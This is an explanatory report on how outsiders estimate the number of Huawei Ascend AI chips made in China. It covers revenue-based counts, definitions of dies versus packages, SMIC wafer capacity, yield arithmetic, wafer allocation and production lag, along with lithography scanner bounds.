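# Counting AI Chips Made in a State's Own Factories

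## Why sales and customs records miss chips made at home

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running AI models. Developers need tens of thousands of them to train a leading model, so the number in a country roughly limits what its developers can attempt. Governments that restrict chip exports want this number, and a body overseeing an agreement to limit AI development would need it. Decent estimates exist for most of the world's accelerators because Nvidia, the American company that sells the most, reports its revenue every quarter, and customs offices log the chips that cross a border. But a chip that a state designs, makes and installs at home does not go through customs, and its maker may publish nothing about it.

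China is the main case. Huawei, the electronics company, designs the Ascend accelerators, and SMIC, China's leading foundry (a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs), manufactures them. In autumn 2026 Huawei's head, Eric Xu, said that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), a Russian news report. Huawei added that figures on Nvidia's share of the Chinese market are hard to gather. If Xu is right, the larger of the two supplies is now the domestic one, which outsiders see less of.

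### The ordinary count: revenue divided by price

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, works out Nvidia's shipments from money. Nvidia reports what it earns from "Compute", a category that leaves out networking gear, gaming cards and chips for cars: $102.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025. Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99% of this pays for hardware. It then splits each quarter's revenue among products, mostly by following what Nvidia tells investors. In the quarter to January 2025, for example, the new Blackwell generation brought in $11 billion, and a quarter later it made up nearly 70% of data-centre compute revenue. Finally it divides by an average price pieced together from press reports and analysts:

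*chips of one type = compute revenue × that type's share of revenue ÷ its average price*

The price per chip is the uncertain part of an estimate based on revenue. Reported prices for the H100, the flagship of the earlier Hopper generation, range from $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some include the server around the chip. Epoch AI puts total Hopper revenue through October 2025 at about $126 billion, which implies sales of 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or about 5 million at $25,000.

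The method's one good test came in late 2025, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips through October, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell. The two errors nearly cancel in the total, so the model may be assigning some revenue to the wrong generation. Epoch AI lists this as a possible explanation, along with slightly overestimated Blackwell prices, but does not resolve the difference.

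So we can expect an error of about 10 or 15% per product when a company has audited revenue, managers who talk openly and heavy press coverage. The error grows quickly when there is less information. For example, Amazon gives no quarterly revenue for Trainium2, the accelerator it designs for its own cloud. Epoch AI first estimated from data centres and analysts' reports that 2.5 million existed, but Amazon then disclosed a figure of 1.4 million.

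The revenue method needs at least one company in the supply chain to disclose what it earned from the chips. The chips don't have to reach the open market. Google designs its TPU accelerators and until recently kept them all, but it buys them through Broadcom, a listed company that reports its AI revenue, and Epoch AI uses that revenue to estimate the number of TPUs. The method can also work when the buyers are Chinese. Analysts could estimate that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s, a weakened chip for the Chinese market, in 2024 because those chips brought in over $12 billion in sales.

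### Where the method fails for Huawei

Huawei does not disclose how many Ascend chips it makes or sells. Epoch AI has a revenue model even for Google's in-house chips, but it has none for Huawei and takes Huawei's chip volumes from other analysts.

The other two inputs, product mix and price, are also uncertain. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that the newer Ascend 910C made up about four-fifths of the 2025 product mix, while the brokerage Bernstein estimates half. In its study of Huawei's chips, Epoch AI says there is no authoritative price for the latest model, the 950DT, and assumes about $20,000. A 384-chip Huawei system has a published price of $8.2 million, or about $21,000 per chip, but that includes the servers and the network.

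Published totals for 2025 range from 200,000 Ascend chips, a US Commerce Department figure, to about 800,000. Differing definitions may explain some of this fourfold gap. Epoch AI suggests that the low figure may cover only chips made entirely within China, whereas many Ascends have contained foreign-made dies and memory.

Looking at Huawei's customers doesn't help either. CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, names Baidu, Tencent and iFLYTEK, all Chinese companies, among the buyers of the Ascend 910B. Huawei also rents out the chip through its own cloud, and when it moves a chip into its own data centre, there may be no sale at all. Domestic manufacture alone doesn't explain the missing data, since the annual report of Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer listed in Shanghai, gives the number of units it made and sold.

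### From design to data centre

Without a sales figure, an outsider has to count the chip itself, or something that goes into it, at some point on its way.

An AI chip starts as a design, which for Huawei's Ascend chips comes from its subsidiary HiSilicon. There is nothing physical to count at this stage, but the design fixes the figures that every later estimate depends on, such as the size of each die (a piece of silicon cut from a wafer), the number of dies in a chip and the amount of memory beside them.

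The foundry then prints the design onto wafers, discs of silicon that each hold dozens of dies of this size. Its capacity is measured in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers it begins processing each month. SMIC also makes phone processors and other firms' AI chips, so an outsider needs to know both its capacity and Huawei's share of it to estimate how many AI chips it makes for Huawei.

The next steps are cutting and testing. The number of good dies is the number of wafers times dies per wafer times yield, the share of dies that work. Yield depends partly on what the manufacturer chooses to sell, because it can switch off a die's faulty cores and sell the die with the rest. CSET found 20 to 25 active cores in the 910B, against 30 to 32 in the original Ascend 910 of 2019, and thought the likely reason was poor yield or scarce factory capacity. Lockwood's *Ascend 910*, a reference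 page that draws on Huawei's own documents, lists the 950DT in grades of 36, 32 and 28 cores, so a die with too few working cores for the top grade can still be sold in a lower one. Manufacturers may then store good dies in what the industry calls a die bank.

In packaging, an assembler turns dies into a finished chip by setting the logic dies, which do the arithmetic, on a densely wired base with memory next to them. For most accelerators, this is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), itself a stack of memory dies. At this stage, an outsider can count finished packages, or count memory stacks and divide by the number each package needs. Some packages fail, and Epoch AI assumes that 80% succeed when it estimates how much memory Huawei has used. It also allows five months from the start of a memory wafer to the finished chip, so wafers started in September count toward the next year's output.

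Packages go into servers, and servers into data centres. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes a SuperPod as a set of cabinets that works as one computer, with 48 servers of eight 910Cs each, or 384 chips in total. Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, told an audience in Shanghai that Huawei had deployed more than 300 SuperPods since March, each with up to 384 chips. That suggests around 115,000 installed 910Cs. Lockwood records from the following year's keynote that the number of SuperPods had passed 1,000 by September 2026, which would mean about 384,000 chips. These estimates are neither minimums nor maximums, because Huawei had deployed more SuperPods than the round numbers used here, but some may hold fewer than 384 chips. They also leave out any 910Cs that Huawei sold in another form.

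### The Ascend products

Four products appear often in estimates of Chinese output. The 910B led in 2024 and the 910C in 2025. The 950PR and 950DT are the 2026 generation.

| Chip | Logic dies per package | Size of each die | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 1 | 666 mm² | 64 GB of HBM in four stacks (32 GB in two stacks on one model) |
| Ascend 910C | 2 | about 665 mm² | 128 GB of HBM in eight stacks |
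| Ascend 950PR | 2 | about 400 mm² | 128 or 112 GB of lower-speed memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 2 | about 400 mm² | 144 or 96 GB of HBM |

*Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*, from Tom's Hardware, gives the 910B's measured die size as 21.32 by 31.22 mm. The other die sizes come from Epoch AI. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes the 910C as having two identical dies that share eight memory stacks.

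Huawei cut the logic silicon in each package from roughly 1,330 mm² in the 910C to 800 mm² in the 950, so the same wafers now make more packages. The 950PR and 950DT use the same logic die with different memory, so even a perfect count of 950 dies would not reveal how many of each chip Huawei had made. Huawei calls both chips' memory HBM, but Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's is closer to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type. If so, a count based on HBM supply would miss the 950PR altogether.

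### Dies, packages, installed chips and H100-equivalents

*StrataCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for SuperPods, puts the number of 910Cs in a full SuperPod at 384. *IndexServe* (2026), published four months later, puts it at 768. Both describe 48 servers, but *StrataCL* counts each package as a 910C, while *IndexServe* counts each die. *IndexServe* gives each "910C NPU" (NPU is Huawei's word for an accelerator) 64 GB of memory and 24 matrix cores, which are *StrataCL*'s figures for one die.

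Nvidia also sometimes counts dies instead of packages. The 3 million Blackwells in Huang's disclosure appeared as 6 million on his slide because he counted the two dies in each package as separate processors. Epoch AI had to halve the number before comparing it with its model. Nvidia also announced a rack as the NVL144 in 2025 and renamed it the NVL72 in 2026, without changing what was in it. The first name seems to have misled Xu. In his Shanghai speech, he said Huawei's coming 8,192-chip SuperPod would have 56.8 times as many processors as the NVL144, which compares Huawei's packages with Nvidia's dies. If packages are counted for both, the ratio is about 114.

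"The number of chips" can mean four quantities: dies made, packages finished, chips installed and running, or H100-equivalents, which measure computing power against Nvidia's H100. Suppose a foundry delivers a million good dies for the 910C. Each package takes two dies, so the assembler can attempt 500,000 packages, and at an 80% success rate 400,000 of them work. If a quarter of those (an invented share) are still in warehouses or unpowered racks on the day of the count, 300,000 are running. A 910C has about 0.8 times the peak speed of an H100, so the running chips equal about 240,000 H100-equivalents. A newspaper could print any of these figures as China's output, though the largest is about four times the smallest.

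Published datasets count chips at different stages. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, probably the most detailed public count, tries to count chips that have been delivered and are ready for installation, whether or not anyone has switched them on. In most of its 90% confidence intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower.

Adding up unlike chips means little, so Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion, then multiplies by the number of chips. The 910C does not handle the H100's 8-bit format natively, so Epoch AI's Huawei study compares 16-bit speeds, roughly 800 trillion against 989 trillion, which makes a 910C about 0.8 H100e. The same arithmetic gives 0.52 for the best grade of the 950DT and 0.41 for a lower grade, the latter based on Huawei's specification for an eight-chip server. The newer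 950DT therefore scores well below the 910C, which contains far more silicon.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, nearly twice as many. Measured in H100-equivalents, production rises by only about two-thirds, from 530,000 to 880,000, because most of the 2026 total is Ascend 950s, each equivalent to half an H100.

The H100e is a crude measure of what chips can do, as Epoch AI admits. It ignores memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory. The 950PR and 950DT have similar H100e scores, but the 950PR moves 1.6 terabytes per second and the 950DT moves 4. The 950DT is therefore much better at generating answers, which requires a model to read its weights from memory repeatedly. Epoch AI projects that Huawei could produce around 1 million H100e in 2028 using only Chinese-made HBM. Rating the same chips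 by bandwidth raises that figure to 2.8 million.

The H100e also leaves out software. On one Nvidia system, SemiAnalysis measured nearly five times the output per chip after changing only the program that runs the model. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so the H100e probably overstates Ascend's practical performance. Even peak speeds depend on which of a chip's units the manufacturer counts. Huawei's advertised maximum rose from 320 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the original Ascend 910 to 400 trillion for the 910B, and CSET found that a quarter of that gain came from counting units that Huawei had previously left out.

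## Estimates from wafer capacity and yield

A foundry cannot make a die without a wafer, so the number of wafers that China's factories can process puts a ceiling on the number of AI chips they can make. Analysts get from one to the other by multiplication:

*good dies per year = wafer starts per year × share going to AI chips × dies per wafer × yield*

For the 910C and the 950, the number of packages is at most half the number of good dies. Dies per wafer can be calculated with simple geometry, but the other three inputs come from leaks, analysts' models and guesses, and published figures for them often differ by a factor of two or more. Because the formula multiplies the inputs, their errors multiply too, and its estimate for 2026 can range from about 1 million good Ascend dies to about 10 million.

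### Dies per wafer and the yield law

The standard wafer is 300 mm across and has an area of about 70,700 mm². Dividing by the 910B's 666 mm² gives 106 dies, but that is too many, because dies are rectangles and any that would hang over the rim are useless. A common approximation subtracts an allowance for the rim:

*dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)*

Here *d* is the wafer's diameter and *A* is the die's area. For the 910B the allowance is 26 dies, which leaves 80. SemiWiki, an industry forum, quotes the figure of 80 from *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a March 2025 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Smaller dies waste less of the rim. A wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 mm², or 459 of 137 mm², the size of one of Huawei's phone processors.

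Size also affects how many of the dies work. Suppose that defects land on the wafer at random, *D* of them per square centimetre on average. A die of area *A* then catches *A × D* defects on average, and the chance that it catches none is

*yield = exp(−A × D)*

Doubling the area of a die therefore squares its yield, so a process that gets 70% at one size gets 49% at twice that size. Epoch AI illustrates the law with the Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² phone processor, and assumes that 70% of these dies work. That implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre, and at that density an 800 mm² die would yield only 12%. The same density gives about 18% for the 910C's 665 mm² die.

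The law slightly underestimates the yield of large dies. Defects tend to cluster, leaving some dies with several and others with none. The law also counts any die with even one defect as lost, although Huawei can often switch off the faulty core and sell the rest.

### From 10 million dies to 1 million

The researcher Erich Grunewald used this kind of calculation to forecast China's chip supply for 2026. He begins with 60,000 wafer starts per month, or 720,000 a year, on SMIC's most advanced lines. He allocates 75% of them (540,000) to Huawei and assumes that half of Huawei's wafers carry AI chips. That leaves 270,000 wafers a year for Ascend, enough for 21.6 million dies at 80 per wafer. He uses a yield of about 47%, the mean of 35%, 40% and 65%.

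Multiplying these figures gives about 10 million good dies. Grunewald's median is slightly lower, about 9.4 million. The difference could arise because a model that draws its inputs from ranges won't give exactly the product of the middle values, or because he assumes 75 dies per wafer instead of 80. His 9.4 million dies would be enough for 4.7 million 910Cs before packaging losses, three times the number of Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Grunewald also expects fewer chips than that, because he thinks a memory shortage will leave many of the dies unused.

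In February 2026, Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output to meet AI* cited two people who put China's output of advanced chips at less than 20,000 wafers. The next estimate changes two of the inputs, assuming a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month and using the 18% yield from Epoch AI's phone example.

| | Grunewald's inputs | Low case |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts per month | 60,000 | 20,000 |
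| Share going to Huawei | 75% | 75% |
| Share of Huawei's wafers for AI chips | 50% | 50% |
| Ascend wafers per year | 270,000 | 90,000 |
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 80 |
| Yield | 47% | 18% |
| Good dies per year | about 10 million | about 1.3 million |

Capacity accounts for slightly more of the drop than yield. Lowering capacity alone would cut the total by a factor of three, to 3.4 million, while lowering yield alone would cut it by a factor of 2.6, to 3.8 million. Both columns assume that 37.5% of the wafers go to Ascend, which might be just as uncertain. If the share were 10%, each total would fall by almost a factor of four.

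Huawei's reported plans are closer to the low case. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays a Bloomberg report that Huawei would make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, including enough for about 600,000 910Cs. But Huawei presumably plans around the memory it expects to get, so the report does not rule out that SMIC could make many more.

It also means little when two estimates agree on the total. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* combines 50,000 wafers a month with a 20% yield to get 400,000 910Cs a month, or 9.6 million dies a year. This is almost exactly Grunewald's figure, but Wccftech assumes that every wafer goes to Ascend and that the yield is less than half of his, so the totals agree only because these differences cancel.

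### How many wafers SMIC can start

The higher capacity figures come mainly from SemiAnalysis. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put SMIC's total capacity at 7nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They call this a conservative estimate. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC was aiming for 50,000 7nm wafers a month by the end of 2025.

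Nikkei Asia's figure is less than half as large, even though it covers the whole country and came out only two months after the end of 2025. The article gives current output as under 20,000 wafers and the goal as 100,000 in one to two years, without specifying a time unit for either. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) also omits the unit, while Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* gives them as monthly. The monthly reading must be right, because 20,000 wafers a year would hold only about 9 million Kirin processors even if every die worked, and Huawei ships tens of millions of phones a year.

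The gap may arise because Nikkei Asia's sources meant actual output, whereas Patel and colleagues estimated what the lines could process. They may also define "advanced" differently. An executive told Nikkei Asia that SMIC does not explicitly describe any of its facilities as advanced, so there is no official list of lines to add up. Neither explanation is confirmed, and a careful estimate for early 2026 has to allow for a range from a little under 20,000 to about 50,000.

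SMIC's published figures don't help much, because the disputed advanced lines are a small part of the company. According to TrendForce, SMIC's total capacity at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 1.059 million 200 mm wafers a month. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area, so this equals about 470,000 300 mm wafers. The advanced lines would make up 4% of that at 20,000 wafers a month and 10% at 45,000. SMIC also reports the share of its capacity in use, which was 97.3% in the third quarter of 2026 according to the Chinese business commentary *是时候重估中芯国际了* (Eastland, 2026). But this is a company-wide average, and utilization on the advanced lines could be well above or below it without changing it noticeably.

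Zafar reports in *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* that the bank expected SMIC to make at best 18,000 AI-chip wafers a month by 2027. Grunewald's inputs imply 22,500 a month in 2026 for Huawei alone. The two forecasts can't both be right, and including the wafers SMIC processes for other AI chip designers would widen the gap.

In a widely read sentence about SMIC's capacity, Patel and colleagues write that it takes at most 20,000 wafers a month "to produce millions of Ascend die per month". This is a mistake, and they probably meant per year. At 80 dies per wafer, 20,000 wafers hold 1.6 million dies, so even a perfect yield would not produce 2 million in a month. At a 30% yield, 20,000 wafers a month give 5.8 million good dies a year, and the hardware site 3DTested restates the claim as several million chips annually.

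SMIC is also about to lose its place as China's only maker of 7nm-class chips. Dawn's *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026), a Reuters report from March, says that Hua Hong, the country's second-largest chipmaker, is preparing a 7nm process in Shanghai with Huawei's help. Two of Reuters' sources said Hua Hong plans to be able to make a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026 and to add more capacity later. Biren, a Chinese designer of AI chips, is using the line for prototypes. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* says this capacity will probably be enough mainly for small-scale production.

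A line that runs 3,000 wafers a month for a full year, with 80 dies per wafer and a 20% yield, makes about 580,000 good dies, nearly half of the low-case total. But almost none of those dies can arrive in 2026 if the line reaches this capacity only in December. Huawei-linked factories may add more, but the evidence for those is mostly about buildings and equipment.

### What counts as a working die

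Reported yields for large AI dies on SMIC's N+2 process, its second-generation 7nm-class technology, range from about 20% to 40%. Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* recounts an early 2025 Financial Times report that the yield of the 910C had reached nearly 40% and that Huawei was aiming for 60%. According to TechPowerUp, the yield had doubled in a year.

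Later yield estimates were lower. Analysts at the Japanese bank Mizuho, in a note quoted by Wccftech, called SMIC's yields "fairly low" and estimated them at about 30%. TechNode applies that figure specifically to the 910C. For Cambricon, Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026 as China accelerates domestic hardware* cites a Bloomberg report of roughly 20% on the company's largest dies. This is hard to compare with the Ascend figures because the report does not give the size of those dies.

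The yield law makes it possible to check what each figure would mean for chips of other sizes on the same process.

| Yield at about 666 mm² | Good dies per wafer | Defects per cm² | Same process, 137 mm² phone chip | Same process, 400 mm² die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% (Epoch AI's phone example) | 14 | 0.26 | 70% | 35% |
| 20% (CSIS) | 16 | 0.24 | 72% | 38% |
| 30% (Mizuho) | 24 | 0.18 | 78% | 49% |
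| 40% (Financial Times) | 32 | 0.14 | 83% | 58% |
| 47% (Grunewald's mean) | 37 | 0.11 | 85% | 63% |

All five rows imply a plausible yield for phone chips. An analyst who knew only that 70 to 85% of SMIC's phone chips work could estimate Huawei's phone output fairly well. But for AI chips, the same range of defect densities allows anywhere from 14 to 37 good dies per wafer.

The figures may also measure different things. CSIS, in a passage quoted by SemiWiki, is unusually clear about what its 20% means. A source told CSIS that about 16 of the 80 dies on a 910B wafer were fully functional, meaning that they had no defects or none that hurt performance. Unknown shares of the rest worked with degraded performance or did not work at all. The 20% is therefore the yield of fully functional dies, and Huawei could put a larger share of the dies into some product.

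How much higher the yield is depends on the design. At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, a 665 mm² die has 1.7 defects on average, and 18% of dies have none. This example assumes that half of the die's area consists of cores that Huawei can switch off one by one, and that a defect anywhere else ruins the die. The yield then rises to 33% if Huawei accepts dies with one faulty core, and to 40% if it accepts two. The one-half share is invented, but the example shows that reports of 20%, 30% and 40% could all describe the same wafers, graded by different standards. The doubling that the Financial Times reported might therefore come partly from looser grading rather than a cleaner process.

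CSIS wrote that there was little demand for Huawei's degraded chips. That had probably changed by 2026, since the 950DT comes in lower grades. A count of chips should use a yield that includes every die that ends up in a product. An estimate of computing power should combine that yield with the average speed of all the grades, because combining a 40% yield with the top grade's speed overstates the performance of the weaker dies.

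A reported yield for the 910C could mean the share of dies that pass their tests or the share of finished packages that work. If a reported 40% already includes packaging losses at Epoch AI's assumed 80% success rate, the die yield is 50%. An analyst who then applied the 80% rate to the 40% figure would count the packaging losses twice.

### Why Huawei made its dies smaller

Huawei reduced its die size from 665 mm² in the 910C to 400 mm² in the 950, likely because of yield, according to Epoch AI. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that leads the industry, but Epoch AI expects the 950 to depend much more on SMIC.

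At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, the yield law gives about 14 good 910C dies per wafer (80 × 18%), enough for seven packages. For the smaller 950 die, it gives about 50 per wafer (143 × 35%), enough for 25 packages, or about 3.6 times as many. If yield did not depend on die size, Huawei would get only 1.8 times as many packages per wafer.

Each 950 is slower than a 910C, but each wafer yields more of them. At about 0.8 H100-equivalents (H100e) per 910C and 0.52 for the best grade of the 950DT, computing power per wafer rises from about 6 H100e to 13. Some of that increase comes from changes to the process and the design, not from the smaller dies.

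The smaller dies also raise output in the low case. Its 90,000 Ascend wafers a year produce only 1.3 million dies for the 910C, but about 4.5 million for the 950. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes roughly 1.07 million 950s. With an 80% success rate in packaging, these need about 2.7 million good dies, or 4,400 wafers a month. So even if Nikkei Asia's sources are right about capacity, SMIC could make the logic dies Epoch AI expects Huawei to use in its 950s, though a calculation using the 910C's die size would wrongly show a shortfall.

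This assumes that the defect rate of SMIC's newer process is as low as that of its older one. According to Nikkei Asia, Huawei's latest Ascend chips use N+3, a denser version of SMIC's 7nm-class technology. SMIC cannot buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, so it uses older deep-ultraviolet machines and prints fine patterns in several exposures, a method called multi-patterning. heise online notes that the wafer must be aligned precisely for each exposure, and that multiple exposures raise the defect rate.

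Laboratories have examined N+3 closely, but mostly through a phone chip, the Kirin 9030. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identifies the process as a scaled version of SMIC's 7nm-class technology, still well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5nm processes. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, found that it matches the density of TSMC's N6, an improved 7nm process. SMIC reaches that density with far more aggressive multi-patterning than TSMC needs, which makes the process more complex and harder to control. A TechInsights analyst quoted by 3DTested expects "significant yield" challenges.

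Microscopes can show the shape of the transistors on a chip that worked, but not how many chips failed. The only figures for N+3's yield are rumours about SMIC's "5nm" process, which is apparently the same process. Wccftech reports a claim of 60 to 70%, which another tipster dismissed as invented, while a Korean press report on SemiWiki gives an expected yield of around 30%. These figures are nearly useless without a die size, because larger dies have lower yields. If 65% referred to the Kirin 9030, which measures about 140 mm², a 400 mm² Ascend die would yield about 29%. If 30% referred to the Kirin, the Ascend die would yield about 3%, and Huawei could hardly have planned to sell hundreds of thousands of Ascend 950s.

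Smaller dies partly offset this risk. If N+3 had 0.52 defects per square centimetre, twice the density in the phone example, a wafer would still give about 18 good 950 dies, more than the 14 good 910C dies from the cleaner process. But Huawei would then need about 12,500 wafers a month to make the 950s in Epoch AI's estimate, more than the 7,500 that the low case allows. The defect density of N+3 may therefore determine whether logic dies limit Huawei's output. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) suggests that smaller dies with advanced packaging could bring reasonable yields and large volumes.

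### Which wafers become AI chips

Allocation, the share of wafers used for AI chips, is the hardest input to observe. Satellite images may reveal a new factory, and a laboratory can measure a die, but wafers for phone processors go through the same machines as wafers for AI chips. SMIC can change the mix without building anything or ordering new equipment, so even a good measurement of capacity would not show how many wafers become AI chips.

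Phone chips compete strongly for the wafers because they are small. At Epoch AI's assumed defect density, one wafer gives about 320 good Kirin processors or 14 good dies for the 910C. Patel and colleagues say that a relatively low share of SMIC's capacity went to Ascend in 2025 because small mobile processors made better business sense. They warn that this can change quickly. Huawei could make fewer phone chips, and its Chinese rivals Oppo and Xiaomi have theirs made at TSMC, so SMIC does not have to supply the whole country's phones.

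Analysts can count phones in shops much more easily than accelerators in data centres, and phone sales give a rough idea of how many wafers are not available for Ascend. Suppose, for example, that Huawei sells 40 million phones a year with a processor of the Kirin's size. These would need about 10,000 wafers a month, which is half of the capacity that Nikkei Asia's sources describe but less than a quarter of what Patel and colleagues estimate. Grunewald's assumption that half of Huawei's wafers go to AI chips would then be generous at the lower capacity and cautious at the higher one.

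Other AI chip designers take a further share of SMIC's capacity. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes that limited capacity as a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design skill. Cambricon reportedly aims to deliver about 500,000 accelerators in 2026, including up to 300,000 of its leading Siyuan 590 and 690 chips. At a 20% yield, those 300,000 chips would require about 1,600 wafers a month if each held one die as large as the 910B's, or 3,100 if each held two. In the low case, Huawei's competitors share 5,000 wafers a month. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China’s Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) warns that competition for N+2 capacity could sharply limit Cambricon's plans.

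Two people told Nikkei Asia that China's central and local governments help decide how much wafer capacity each chip designer receives. Huawei gets the most support, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, the computer maker Sugon and smaller designers such as Moore Threads and MetaX. This order makes a large share for Huawei plausible, but nobody has published the percentages, and an official decision could change them within a quarter.

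SMIC's own statements are too broad to show how much of its capacity goes to AI accelerators. Gasgoo's *SMIC Q2 China Revenue Surges 22%!* (2026) gives the company's sales by application, with 44% from consumer electronics and 17% from smartphones, but has no category for AI accelerators. Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, reports that co-chief executive Zhao Haijun described strong demand for "AI-related chips", but the article's examples are power chips, speciality memory and controllers rather than accelerators. Zhao also said that SMIC had adjusted its capacity allocation to serve Chinese customers, but did not say which products gained capacity.

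Some analysts avoid this problem by estimating Ascend wafers directly, and their figures for 2025 are closer together than the estimates of SMIC's total capacity. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, or roughly 2.5 million dies. At a 30% yield, that takes about 8,700 wafers a month. According to a press report posted in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, a forum discussion, SMIC planned 7,000 wafers a month for the 910B that year. The forum post is weak evidence, and the 8,700 figure depends on a yield taken from Mizuho. Still, both figures are close to the low case's 7,500 and far below Grunewald's 22,500 for the following year, which would require SMIC to expand Ascend production about threefold.

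### From wafer start to finished chip

Wafers started in December become finished chips the following year. Each wafer goes through hundreds of steps in the factory, and more with multi-patterning, followed by testing and packaging. Epoch AI allows five months from wafer start to finished chip for memory wafers, which is a reasonable guide for logic wafers too. Other estimates run as long as eight months.

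The lag matters because capacity is growing. If SMIC's advanced capacity rises steadily from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 at the end of 2026, and grew at the same pace before that, then with no lag SMIC would start the wafers for 2026's chips at an average rate of 52,500 a month. With a five-month lag the average is about 46,000, and with an eight-month lag it is 42,500. If the 60,000 in Grunewald's calculation is a year-end figure, applying it to the whole year overstates output. A five-month lag would reduce the 10 million dies to about 7.8 million, and an eight-month lag to about 7.1 million.

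The lag matters even more in a faster expansion. If China went from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers a month over two years, it would average 40,000 a month in the first year. But the chips finished that year would come from an average of only about 27,000 wafers a month with a five-month lag, or about 22,000 with an eight-month lag, so the new lines would add little to the number of finished chips for most of a year.

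Storing dies can make the delay much longer. Patel and colleagues say that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC and used them through 2024 and 2025, so its shipments in those years included chips made without SMIC's wafers. SMIC's own dies can also sit in storage if there is no memory to package them with. An analyst estimating SMIC's capacity from finished chips therefore needs to know where the dies came from and how many are still in storage.

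## Estimates from chipmaking equipment and factory sites

An analyst who doubts the published figures for SMIC's capacity can try counting its machines instead. Customs and revenue records are missing for the chips, but many of the machines that make Ascend chips were imported through customs, and the largest companies that sell such machines report their revenue.

The best machine to count is the immersion scanner, which prints circuit patterns by shining deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a thin layer of water onto the wafer. An advanced wafer made without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light goes through an immersion scanner dozens of times. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* puts the Dutch company ASML's share of the immersion scanner market at 98.7%.

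Other equipment is a poorer guide because China increasingly makes its own. Domestic suppliers' share of Chinese factories' equipment purchases rose from about 10% to 35% in three years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. In 2025 their share was above 40% for etching and thin-film deposition but only 18% for lithography, where most of their machines were for older processes and packaging.

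### From scanners to wafers

The number of scanners limits the number of wafers:

*wafers per month ≤ scanners × wafers per hour × working hours per month ÷ immersion exposures per wafer*

"Wafers per hour" here means passes through the machine, so a wafer that needs 50 exposures uses up 50 of them.

The number of exposures is hard to estimate. The critical layers, which have the finest details, need multi-patterning. *The Impact of EUV on the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Jones, 2018) describes a 7nm process without EUV in which each layer of contacts and vias, the small vertical connections between layers, takes three exposures. Its cost model uses 83 masks (the stencils that carry the patterns) for the whole process. That is too many for this formula, because older and cheaper machines can print some of the layers.

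At its 2016 investor day, ASML put a 7nm process at 54 immersion steps without EUV, or 19 immersion steps and 9 EUV steps with it. These numbers come from a summary in a forum thread started by user nl, *Latest update on EUV, immersion and ASML's roadmap for 2020-2025*. One participant in the thread objected that the counts were too high and made "a better story" for EUV, which ASML was trying to sell.

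Jones's figures support that objection. In ASML's comparison, 9 EUV steps replace 35 immersion steps, but in Jones's version of a 7nm process, 9 EUV layers replace only 23. Adding those 23 to ASML's remaining 19 gives 42 immersion exposures instead of 54. This is close to the estimate in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023) that SMIC's 7nm process has over 60 lithography layers, about 40 of them critical. A range of 40 to 60 immersion exposures seems reasonable.

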